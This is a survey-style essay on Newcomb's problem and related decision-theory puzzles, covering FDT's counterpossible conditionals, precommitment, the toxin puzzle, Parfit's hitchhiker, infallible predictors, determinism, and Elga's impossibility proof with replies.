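Yudkowsky and Soares's formula evaluates one act at a time, given one set of observations. They say in a note that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case where the two versions can differ. A thousand identical deterministic agents each receive a different serial number, and each may pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing.

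On loops's reading, nobody volunteers under the act-by-act version, because agents with different numbers have different inputs and treat their decisions as independent. The policy version favours arrangements such as "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does". The agent with number 1 then loses a dollar so that the others can be rich, even though it already knows its number. A thousand such arrangements are equally good, and the published theory includes no method for the agents to settle on one.

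### Supposing that a fixed program gave a different output

To compare two options, an FDT agent must suppose at least one output that her procedure does not produce. The output of a deterministic procedure with fixed inputs is a mathematical fact. If FDT outputs one-boxing for a given problem, "FDT outputs two-boxing" is false in the same way as "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

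Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what depends on what in such cases is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. That comparison fits an agent who has not yet worked out her own output, but it is less helpful once she knows her output and still needs to say what would have followed from a different one.

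They considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used some other function. But the predictor examined the function she actually uses, so she would have to suppose that the predictor had treated this function as though it behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This is an ordinary supposition, true of some possible agents. It would work well for a predictor that scans brains, since a different kind of agent would have had a different brain at t0. But a different kind of agent might also have had different genes, so the proposal needs a further rule for FDT to keep two-boxing against the gene predictor.

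Schwarz raises three difficulties with supposing that FDT gives an output it does not in fact give. First, every statement follows from a false mathematical one. If FDT outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million. Second, the agent's credences become incoherent, because she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. Third, FDT is a general function, and it is unclear whether changing its output for one problem would also change its outputs for others. If it would, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

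### Taylor's argument and the available replies

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that the difficulty is philosophical and probably fatal. She criticizes what she calls computational logical counterfactuals, which are conditionals that suppose something false about a particular program, such as that it halts when it actually runs forever, or that it returns a different output from its actual one. She works within a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

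Whenever a program halts with a certain output, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. Adding the assumption that the program returned something else makes the theory inconsistent, so it proves every statement. Working out what would follow from the false output requires choosing which truths to give up and which to keep, and the axioms do not settle that choice. Taylor argues that the problem must be difficult, impossible or badly posed. She thinks it is badly posed because these counterfactuals do not exist. Since FDT needs them, she concludes that nobody can give it an adequate formal definition. She criticizes only Yudkowsky and Soares's formula and leaves aside several related theories.

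One defence of FDT is that CDT has a similar problem. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay says that Pearl's definition of an intervention is ultimately circular, and another asks what makes one possible world the closest in which the agent acts differently. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a robot that guarantees the shortest delivery route. It takes an hour to deliver a pizza, and when the customer produces a 15-minute route, the robot claims that this route would have taken six hours. Because the robot is deterministic, it was logically impossible for it to take the other route, so the problem arises even in ordinary decisions.

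The parallel holds only in part. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist can consider a possible situation in which the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing and she one-boxes. People can also test many causal claims by experiment. For example, someone else can drive the customer's route and time it. But nobody can make a fixed program return a different output on the same input and then observe what the predictor does.

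One could also reply that logicians can already model impossible suppositions. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* agrees that this is not especially hard, but objects that FDT does not specify what depends on what when the agent imagines a change. Even with a formal logic of impossible worlds, an agent would still need to know whether the matching predictor's archive changes along with her output.

Pragmatic FDT tries to do without the counterfactuals. The agent uses a fixed description of her decision process and fixed standards for accepting a match, which together stop her reasoning before it reaches a contradiction. By the proposal's own account, a predictor could defeat it by rewarding her for choosing her second-best option. Pragmatic FDT can therefore guide an agent in familiar cases, but it does not supply the general definition that Taylor says is missing.

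The remaining option relies on the agent's ignorance of her own output. Until she finishes deliberating, she can have credences about the forecast conditional on each output, much as an undecided EDT agent has credences conditional on each act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT along these lines, though in 2017 they lacked a definition of conditional probability that worked for false logical statements. Taylor's argument does not apply to this version, but Bentham's Bulldog's objection does. The agent's output would also be evidence about her genes, so she would have to one-box against the gene predictor too.

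## Choices made before and after the agent is examined

The predictor reads the agent's state at time t0. Until then, she can partly shape that state and so may be able to influence the forecast, but she cannot affect it afterward. What she should do before the reading is therefore a separate question from what she should do after it. If she doesn't know which predictors she will meet, she may also ask what kind of agent to be.

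People who discuss Newcomb's problem easily confuse the question of what to commit to before the scan with the question of what to choose after it. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers used EDT's reasoning. They argued instead that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the opaque box held a million dollars. This is a good reason to commit before the scan, but it does not settle what someone who made no commitment should do afterwards.

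### Burgess's two stages

The philosopher Simon Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has gathered the information for the forecast. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess advises her to commit to one-boxing. In the second stage, she no longer has that influence. *Newcomb paradox again*, a set of slides, quotes his advice: "if you are in the second stage you should two-box".

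Suppose that on Monday morning, before the scan, someone offers the agent a pill that will make her take only the opaque box on Tuesday. The scanner is right nine times in ten. If she takes the pill, the scanner will probably detect its effect on her, so she can expect $900,000. If she declines it and takes both boxes, she can expect $101,000. Because the pill causally affects the forecast, CDT recommends paying up to $799,000 for it. EDT and FDT also recommend committing to one-boxing, but their followers would take one box anyway and don't need to pay for the pill. Yudkowsky notes that all decision theories endorse an irrevocable resolution before the scan.

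If the offer comes after the scan, the pill is worth minus $1,000 under CDT, because it would only make the agent leave the visible $1,000 behind. EDT and FDT still recommend one-boxing. But if the boxes are transparent, EDT also recommends taking both boxes once the agent has seen what they hold. So an EDT agent who expects transparent boxes has the same reason as a CDT agent to buy the pill on Monday, and it is worth $799,000 to either of them.

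EDT's advice can also change over time where CDT's stays the same. In Yudkowsky's example, Newcomb's Soda, experimenters randomly give each person one of two sodas. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and its drinkers later receive $1,000,000. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no prize. Anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

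Before drinking, committing to vanilla gives the agent no evidence about which soda she will get, so under EDT that commitment is worth $501,000, and a commitment to chocolate is worth $500,000. After drinking, chocolate is worth $900,000 under EDT and vanilla $101,000. An EDT agent would therefore pay in advance to prevent herself from following EDT later. CDT recommends vanilla both before and after drinking.

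Burgess's advice is hard to follow without something like the pill. An agent who accepts all of it knows on Monday that she will have reason to take both boxes on Tuesday, and a good scanner can detect that she knows this. To get the million, she has to become someone who will disregard the advice to take both boxes.

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether an ordinary resolution could be enough. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours before the time to drink. In Wolfgang Spohn's version, a "cerebroscope" reads your brain to check for the intention.

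The billionaire rewards you for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not you later drink it. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking it can only make you ill for a day, and you can work this out tonight. Kavka holds that you cannot intend to drink it while planning to change your mind. If you expect to pour the toxin away, you do not intend to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention.

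In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (2021) describes the puzzle as one where agents seem to have an excellent reason to intend an act but no reason to perform it. Burgess (2012) draws the same lesson from Newcomb's problem in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*. On Monday the agent has a reason worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to intend to one-box, but on Tuesday, if Burgess is right, she has no reason to one-box.

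One response is that drinking the toxin is rational. David Gauthier argues that a rational agent should choose among the acts compatible with her commitments, if making those commitments helps her life go as well as possible. Edward McClennen similarly recommends being "resolute", which means carrying out a good plan without paying for a device to enforce it. Mele (1996) criticises both responses in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. *On the Rationalist* explains that such a response must show that the agent has sufficient reason to drink, all things considered. Some reason to drink, such as the value of keeping one's resolutions, is not enough, because the illness may outweigh it.

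*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests that she might create such a reason through what the psychologist George Ainslie called a private side bet. Kavka's rules forbid a bet with anyone else, but she might stake something internal, such as her confidence that she can keep future resolutions. In Newcomb's problem, a stake worth more than $1,000 to her would make one-boxing the better act under CDT even after the scan. But the side bet changes the problem, because Neal's conditions require participants to care only about the money from a single episode. She may also be able to cancel a bet she made with herself.

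Kavka's argument is strongest against someone who expects to act on the best reasons she has at the time. But a person can expect to have a reason to drop an intention without expecting to drop it. A stubborn person who knows she always does what she resolved to do can sincerely intend to drink, even though she foresees that she will have no reason to drink tomorrow. She gets the million and is ill for a day, which is a worthwhile trade on Kavka's terms.

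### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Derek Parfit's example, the predictor is an ordinary person. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises to reward the only driver nearby for rescuing him, but he can pay only once he gets home. He cannot lie convincingly, and he knows that he never does what would be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell that he does not mean his promise, and leaves him in the desert.

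At the roadside, all three theories recommend becoming someone who will pay. After the rescue, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, because the traveller already knows he is safe. FDT recommends paying, just as it recommends leaving the $1,000 when the agent can see the million.

The driver, unlike Kavka's billionaire, cares whether the traveller eventually pays. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and fuel and the reward is $100, so a selfish driver should stop if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%. The traveller would do best to believe sincerely, but wrongly, that he will pay. Yudkowsky points out that if people could produce such beliefs at will, a wise driver would ignore them and look for better evidence. A driver who can tell only whether the traveller is sincere is easier to exploit than one who can also tell whether he will stay sincere.

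The driver in this example just wants to be paid, which also answers the objection that only an eccentric would reward a predicted choice. Yudkowsky thinks people betray their intentions at least slightly, through a blush or a stutter, and imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. If the traveller values his rescue at $1,000,000, a disposition to pay that raises the chance of rescue by even one in ten thousand is worth $100 to him, about what it costs.

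If the driver relied on the traveller's reputation instead, CDT could recommend paying for the sake of future rescues. Yudkowsky shows how such a reason can disappear. Suppose a CDT agent will face Newcomb's problem exactly five times. She will take both boxes in the fifth round, and a predictor who understands her will foresee this, so one-boxing in the fourth round cannot gain her anything later. The same reasoning applies to the third round, and so on back to the first.

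### Agents that rewrite themselves

A program with access to its own source code could do what the pill does. Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. Suppose a CDT agent expects to face a reliable predictor tomorrow and can add an exception to her code that makes her take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Adding it would cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends doing so unless she values her present way of reasoning for its own sake.

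James Joyce accepts that a two-boxer may wish she were the type of person who one-boxes, but denies that this counts against her choice. In his dialogue, Rachel, a two-boxer, envies Irene, who one-boxes. Rachel says she is wishing for Irene's options, but still thinks anyone with those options should take the extra $1,000.

CDT recommends the rewrite only for predictors who have not yet read the agent. Suppose a program rewrites itself at noon on Monday. One predictor copied its code on Sunday, and another will copy it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the program will face a pair of boxes from each predictor. Adding the exception can cause the second predictor to expect one-boxing. The program can no longer influence the first predictor, so one-boxing with that predictor's boxes would cost $1,000. CDT therefore recommends a narrower exception, under which the program takes one box only if the predictor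 read its code after noon on Monday.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal agent sees no point in committing herself once the box has been filled or left empty. But he describes a causal agent, Reena, who resolves to act like an imaginary agent, Gloria, on every such problem she meets. Gloria always makes the choice with the best results when others can foresee it, and she needs no advance warning. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself wholly into Gloria. However, CDT supports this resolution only for future readings, so under CDT Reena should exclude any case in which a predictor has already read her.

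Self-modification therefore does not turn CDT into FDT, which recommends one-boxing against both predictors. The modified program treats two otherwise identical pairs of boxes differently because the predictors examined the agent on different dates. If Sunday's predictor can foresee the rewrite and its exact terms, it leaves the opaque box empty.

The difference may be small in practice if the program cannot find out when a predictor read it. Suppose both predictors are right nine times in ten. A rule of one-boxing whenever the date of the reading is unknown is then worth adopting if there is more than a 1 in 800 chance that the reading comes after the rewrite. A CDT agent that modifies itself sooner will have fewer earlier readings to exclude.

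### What kind of agent to be

Someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem cannot prepare for it specifically, but she might still adopt a general disposition to one-box. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding. He thinks an ideally rational agent may need the ability to bind herself, but that doing so turns her later self into an automaton, who carries out the plan without deciding anything when the boxes appear. On this view, a rational agent can end up one-boxing but cannot rationally *decide* to do so after the scan.

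Schwarz also doubts that one-boxers do better overall. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon tries to find out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concludes that she would two-box there, and nothing if it concludes that she would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right nine times in ten, people disposed to two-box in the ordinary problem average $901,000 and people disposed to one-box average $101,000.

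The two-boxers' advantage of $800,000 is slightly larger than the $799,000 by which one-boxers lead in the ordinary problem. An agent who faced either problem with equal probability should therefore slightly prefer to be a two-boxer. If the ordinary problem is more likely than about 50.03%, she should prefer to be a one-boxer.

Yudkowsky would probably call the demon unfair. He judges decision theories only on problems where the outcome depends on choices the agent actually faces in that problem, and the demon rewards a choice from a different problem. This restriction is reasonable for judging how well someone reasons, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which disposition will earn her more, since the demon's money counts toward her earnings even if the demon is unfair.

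How often each kind of problem occurs matters more. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The commenter seems right that trustworthiness is usually rewarded, but the rewards often come through causal effects that CDT already counts.

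### Decisions that begin before the scan

Burgess assumes that an agent in the second stage still has her decision to make. Spohn (2012) questions this in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it self-pitying to complain that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. He now argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing if the agent decides before the predictor reads her state.

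In Eells's tickle defence, some factor that precedes the agent's decision causes both the forecast and the act. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause. A causal theorist must then count the million as an effect of deciding to one-box. Spohn insists that this involves no backward causation, because the decision precedes everything it affects.

He illustrates the difference with a variant of the smoking case. If the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, an agent would do better not to have the desire.

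On Spohn's account of the toxin puzzle, being decided before midnight includes refusing to reconsider, so the agent drinks the toxin the next day "without wasting any further thought". The account is less natural for someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the scan. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people can have a settled belief that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. An unexamined commitment could influence the scanner, but she never chose it in order to get the million. CDT can approve of her having had the commitment and still recommend two-boxing if she is able to do it.

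Viger and colleagues try to repair the account by treating a decision as a process that begins before the reading and ends with the act. They compare it to a golf swing, where the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who plans to skip it will hit the ball badly. They also accept that if a contestant fell ill and an unexamined friend took her place, the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's decision had no connection with the forecast.

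The golf analogy supports committing before the scan, which causal theorists already recommend. A golfer who *plans* to stop her swing early spoils the part before impact. But if she swings normally and feels a sudden pain in her shoulder after hitting the ball, stopping will not change where it lands.

Neal objects that both accounts seem to contradict common sense, because people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. Viger and colleagues had already argued in their 2019 paper that a good predictor would also foresee a late change of mind. They imagine a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor must also be convinced, and then takes both. If the predictor is right about such players nine times in ten, they average $101,000, the same as people who meant to take both boxes from the start.

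The agent can't reliably trick the predictor by changing her mind, but it doesn't follow that she had already decided on Monday. A forecaster can predict on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, even though the rain hasn't started. Similarly, the scanner may detect the causes of a decision that the agent has not yet made. Spohn's argument gives a causal theorist reason to one-box only if she had already decided before the scan.

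## Predictors who cannot be wrong and choices already determined

Most of the predictors discussed so far make occasional mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent is certain the forecast matches whatever she does. She can then rule out taking one box and finding it empty, or taking both and leaving with $1,001,000. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, notes that this version may tempt even people who think two-boxing is right in the other versions to one-box.

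### When two of the four outcomes disappear

The political scientist John Ferejohn redrew the payoff table so that its columns show whether the forecast is right, instead of what the predictor forecast:

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. If the agent is certain that she is in the first column, one-boxing is clearly better. Craig (1987) uses this table in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* to defend one-boxing. But a causal theorist will reject the columns, because CDT requires columns that the act cannot influence. If the predictor has already forecast one-boxing, taking both boxes would make the forecast wrong, so the agent's act affects which column she is in.

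Terence Horgan reaches the same advice through counterfactuals. To evaluate two-boxing, someone who is going to one-box has to imagine acting differently. She can keep the forecast as it is and let the predictor be wrong, as Lewis does, or keep the predictor right and let the forecast be different. Horgan prefers the second approach. He argues that she should ignore worlds in which the predictor errs, because she is virtually certain that it has not erred, and this certainty does not rest on any belief about which act she will choose.

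A two-boxer has a good answer to this. The agent can evaluate an act she won't perform only by imagining a world that isn't actual, so being sure that a world isn't actual can't be a reason to ignore it. Horgan later called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate". Craig thinks this concedes too much, and cites Horgan's own example of a Newcomb problem in which two-boxers die. But the example is the "why ain'cha rich?" objection with higher stakes, and Lewis's reply would be the same.

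Craig mainly considers a predictor who is God. He argues that if the agent were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would, and the opaque box would be empty. He says this requires no backward causation, since her act makes a statement about the future true and God knows all true statements. If God cannot possibly be mistaken, there is no possible world in which she takes both boxes and finds the million, so even someone who holds the past fixed, as Lewis does, has no such world to consider.

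Craig accepts the strange consequence that if an agent who had resolved to take one box could see the million, she would know that taking both boxes would mean the million had been a hallucination or otherwise unreal.

Little of this applies to a brain scanner, because the scanner fails in some possible worlds, even if only in ones with different laws of nature. Lewis can use one of those worlds to say what would happen if the agent took both boxes.

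### Whether certainty should matter

Ahmed, who considers it irrational to treat a certainly correct predictor as a special case, adds in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that doing so is an instance of a well-documented cognitive illusion. The standard payoffs support the charge of irrationality:

| Reliability | EDT's advantage for one-boxing | CDT's advantage for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
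| 99% | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $997,000 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing dramatic happens in the last row. Someone who takes both boxes at 99.9% and one box at 100% is following neither theory.

People also give certainty too much weight in other choices. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer a sure prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances are cut to a quarter, most people prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, and it would explain why the last tenth of a percentage point feels so important in Newcomb's problem.

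Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives an example in which the causal theorist also makes no exception for certainty. You may take the left box or the right box. Each holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take the left one, and $10 if the predictor expected you to take the right one. You are certain that the prediction is correct. EDT recommends the left box, even at a price of up to $90. CDT is indifferent, because swapping boxes never changes what you get.

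Gallow grants that taking the left box is intuitive, but says causal theorists should regard the intuition as an illusion of control, because you control what you will have reason to believe about the money but not how much there is. A friend who could see into both boxes would think you were throwing away the $90. The evidentialist can reply that the friend's opinion is not a guide to what you should do, because the friend knows the contents and you do not. This is the usual dispute between the two theories, and the arguments would be the same if the predictor were right 99% of the time.

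### Inerrant and infallible predictors

Ahmed's argument concerns an agent who is certain that the forecast is correct. It does not directly address the view that the important difference is between a predictor who never errs and one who could not err. John Martin Fischer (2001) defends this view in a review of Jordan Howard Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*. He thinks the agent should take both boxes if the predictor never errs but could, and one box if the predictor could not err.

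Fischer's argument depends on the principle that an agent can do only what would extend the past as it actually was. Suppose an inerrant predictor has forecast one-boxing. The predictor will be right but could have been wrong, so the actual past has a possible continuation in which the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor forecast two-boxing, taking both boxes again gets her $1,000 more, so she should take both in either case. Fischer thinks this argument avoids the dispute between Lewis and Horgan because it relies on which worlds the agent can bring about, not on counterfactuals.

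Once an infallible predictor has forecast whether an agent will take one box or two, the agent can only do what was forecast. She has no second act to compare it with, so there is no dominance argument. She doesn't know which act is open to her, but she does know that she is much better off in the world where she takes one box. Fischer concludes that taking one box is rational.

Sobel, who would two-box against an inerrant predictor, called this view "doubly strange". He objected, first, that it makes no sense to ask what someone should choose when she has no choice. If she knows that one of two doors is sealed, she can wonder which one she will leave by and hope that it leads to the better prize, but she cannot deliberate about which to use. His second objection was that Fischer's principle implies that whatever she does is the only thing she could have done. Either choice would then be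 rational by default, so one-boxing would be no more rational than two-boxing.

Fischer answers that a person can make a choice even when only one option is open to her. If one door is sealed, she can still weigh her reasons for choosing each door and decide which are better. This is plausible for the doors, because she can try either handle. An infallible forecast of her choice restricts her more, since it also rules out one of the two decisions. Sobel's second objection is harder to answer. Fischer tells her to compare a world she can reach with one she can't, and to prefer the one she would be happier to learn she was in. That is how EDT compares options, and the failure of the dominance argument doesn't give a causal theorist a reason to accept it.

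Fischer's principle also applies to state-reading predictors that are fallible. Suppose Monday's state and the laws of nature together determine what the agent does on Tuesday, and she cannot change the laws. Then only one act is a possible continuation of the past, even if the scanner is right just 60% of the time. If the principle defeats the dominance argument when the predictor is infallible, it also does so when the predictor is this inaccurate, so whether the past determines her act matters more than how accurate the predictor is.

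### Whether a determined act is still chosen

Some philosophers think that a perfect forecast leaves the agent with nothing to decide. Don Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made a forecast, the chooser cannot do otherwise, just as the predictor cannot take the forecast back. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit thought that such a predictor would be evidence that free choice is an illusion, but that people would still have to behave as if their choices were free. Isaac Asimov was a determinist, but he said he would take both boxes to express his preference for free will, even though he expected to lose the million.

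Others conclude that nobody could face Newcomb's problem. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, quotes J. L. Mackie's view that the situation, as intended, "simply cannot occur", and argues that anyone who thinks she is in it should reconsider. The post considers Horgan's version the best statement of the problem, but says that this version is irrelevant to real life and that believing oneself in it would be irrational. If this is right, asking what to do in Newcomb's problem has no practical point.

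The argument leaves out the role of deliberation when an agent's state determines her act. Her state on Monday produces her act on Tuesday through her deliberation. If she stops deliberating because the outcome is already settled, she may get a worse result than if she had continued, and her state on Monday will have determined that too. Kment asks why facts beyond an agent's influence could not determine her act by determining that she makes a genuine decision to perform it.

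Craig defends freedom in another way, arguing that God's knowledge that she will take one box implies only that she *will* not take both, not that she *could* not. This defence works because God's knowledge depends on her act. With a scanner, her act on Tuesday instead depends on the state of her brain on Monday. To call her free in that case, one has to be a compatibilist, someone who holds that an act can be free even though earlier causes determine it.

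Sobel's answer depends on the kind of determinism. On a strong version, every state of the world has a cause at every earlier time, so the causes of Tuesday's act go back to before the agent was born. Sobel argues that this rules out free will if the past and the laws would have been the same whatever she did. On a weaker version, every state has some earlier cause, but the causes may all fall within a short time. An act on Tuesday afternoon could have infinitely many causes, each earlier than the last, that all come after noon that day. Sobel thinks this leaves room for free will. Fischer replies that the weaker version was never the one that worried people. If the weaker version is true, a predictor that reads the agent's state on Monday might also fail, because the scan might come before any of the act's causes.

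Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* shows why a compatibilist who accepts CDT has a problem. He uses the name "soft determinism" for the view that a woman called Suzie is free to take either of two bets, and that at every past time there already existed a cause that determined which one she takes. Suzie believes this. Both bets concern the statement that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now:

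| | Yesterday's state causes Bet 2 | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie takes Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Suzie takes Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, and she cannot influence yesterday's state, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But either bet wins only if yesterday's state caused her to take Bet 2. She will therefore lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2, and she can work this out before she chooses.

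James Joyce defends CDT's advice here. In his 2016 review of Ahmed's book, he argues that if the laws are deterministic, one of the agent's two options is impossible and she does not really face a choice. She should therefore consider only the possibility that the laws are not deterministic, in which case both bets are open to her and Bet 1 is $9 better. In the 2018 conditions described earlier, however, he sounds compatibilist, because he allows that an agent may be certain that each of her acts goes with an earlier brain state and still be free to reconsider. The two positions are consistent if the agent in the 2018 conditions is certain of the link between brain state and act but the laws do not necessitate it.

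Kment objects with a bet on determinism. An agent who bets on determinism gets $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. She is almost sure that determinism is true, but if she considers only the case where it is false, she will bet against it to win $1. The example is damaging because she has no doubt about which bet is likely to pay.

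Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, hold that rational agents face choices even when they take determinism seriously. They keep CDT but exclude any outcome that the agent is certain an act could produce only by violating the laws of nature. Suzie could win $10 from Bet 1 only through such a violation, so she should count only the $1 loss. She should likewise count only the $1 gain from Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

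Kment shows that this rule fails in a slightly different case. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60% chance of landing tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if yesterday's state determined that Suzie takes Bet 2 *or* the coin landed heads. Bet 2 pays $1 if yesterday's state determined that she takes Bet 2 *and* the coin landed tails. Taking Bet 1 gives her a 40% chance of winning, because only heads can help her. Taking Bet 2 gives her a 60% chance. But she could win or lose either bet without violating the laws, so the rule excludes none of these outcomes and still recommends Bet 1.

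### The laws of nature as a predictor

In Suzie's story, yesterday's state and the laws of nature take the place of a predictor. Together they imply what she will do, whether or not anyone works it out.

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) explains why determined choices are awkward for CDT. An agent can influence neither the past nor the laws, so under CDT she holds both fixed. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together imply a single act, so she has no alternatives to compare.

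Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this into a proof. The agent is more than 50% confident in D, the claim that a particular set of deterministic laws, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, is true. She faces two decisions with the same credences, and in each she can raise her hand or keep it down.

In the first decision, raising her hand counts as saying that D is true, and keeping it down counts as saying that D is false. She cares only about being right.

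The second decision has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, given D, implies that she raises her hand now. With the standard amounts, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Raising her hand corresponds to one-boxing and keeping it down to two-boxing.

Elga shows that three attractive claims cannot all be true:

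- **Bet:** the first decision is possible, and she should raise her hand.
- **Two-box:** the second decision is possible, and she should keep her hand down, whatever the sizes of the two prizes.
- **Suppositional:** some decision theory gives both of these verdicts by valuing each act at its expected value on the supposition that she performs it.

The last claim applies to EDT and all the standard versions of CDT. They differ only in how the agent's credences change when she supposes an act.

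The proof uses the probabilities that a theory assigns on each supposition. If D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true, so two entries must be zero:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

1. In the first decision, raising her hand is right with probability a, and keeping it down is right with probability d + f. Bet therefore requires a > d + f.
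2. In the second decision, keeping her hand down gains her the smaller prize. For this to be better however small that prize is, H must be at least as probable when she supposes keeping it down as when she supposes raising it. Two-box therefore requires d ≥ a + b.
3. None of these numbers is negative, so d + f is at least d, and a + b is at least a. Putting the requirements together gives a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a. This says that a is greater than itself, which is impossible.

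An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in D and her theory holds the laws fixed. Supposing she raises her hand, H must be at least 90% probable, so raising it is worth at least $900,000 in the second decision. Supposing she keeps it down, H is at most 10% probable, so keeping it down is worth at most $101,000, and she therefore has to one-box.

Suppose instead that her decision theory holds the past fixed, and that H is 50% probable. If she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so D is at most 50% probable. If she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D is at least 50% likely to be false. She therefore has no reason to prefer asserting D to denying it, even though she is 90% sure of D.

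EDT avoids the contradiction by rejecting Two-box. A causal theorist can also reject it, by holding the laws fixed and allowing that the world in 1900 would have been slightly different if the agent had acted differently. Elga mentions the defence that strange advice is tolerable here because anyone who cares about the state of the world in 1900 has eccentric values. That defence is less useful when the predictor is a brain scanner, because an agent has an ordinary reason to care about her brain state on Monday if it determines whether she gets a million dollars.

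Elga does not choose which claim to give up. He finds each one attractive on its own and wishes he could keep them all.

### Replies to Elga

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts both verdicts and keeps CDT's formula. Fusco rejects the premise that the agent uses the same credences to evaluate the acts in both decisions. The agent may start with the same credences, but learning what the prizes are can change what she expects to do, which changes what she believes about the forecast.

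Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She starts out 75% sure that she will stay, and so 75% sure that the money is in Hoboken. The expected value of staying is then $7.50, and that of going is $3.75. Staying looks even better as she becomes surer that she will stay.

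In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the predictor expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better whatever the forecast was, so she becomes increasingly sure that she will go. Her credences in the two problems start out the same but are very different by the time she acts. If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up and neither act dominates, so CDT is not committed to either act in advance.

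In Elga's first decision, the agent grows confident that she will raise her hand, and in the second she grows confident that she will keep it down. Elga proves that no single set of credences supports both acts, but Fusco replies that the agent never needs to use the same set in both decisions.

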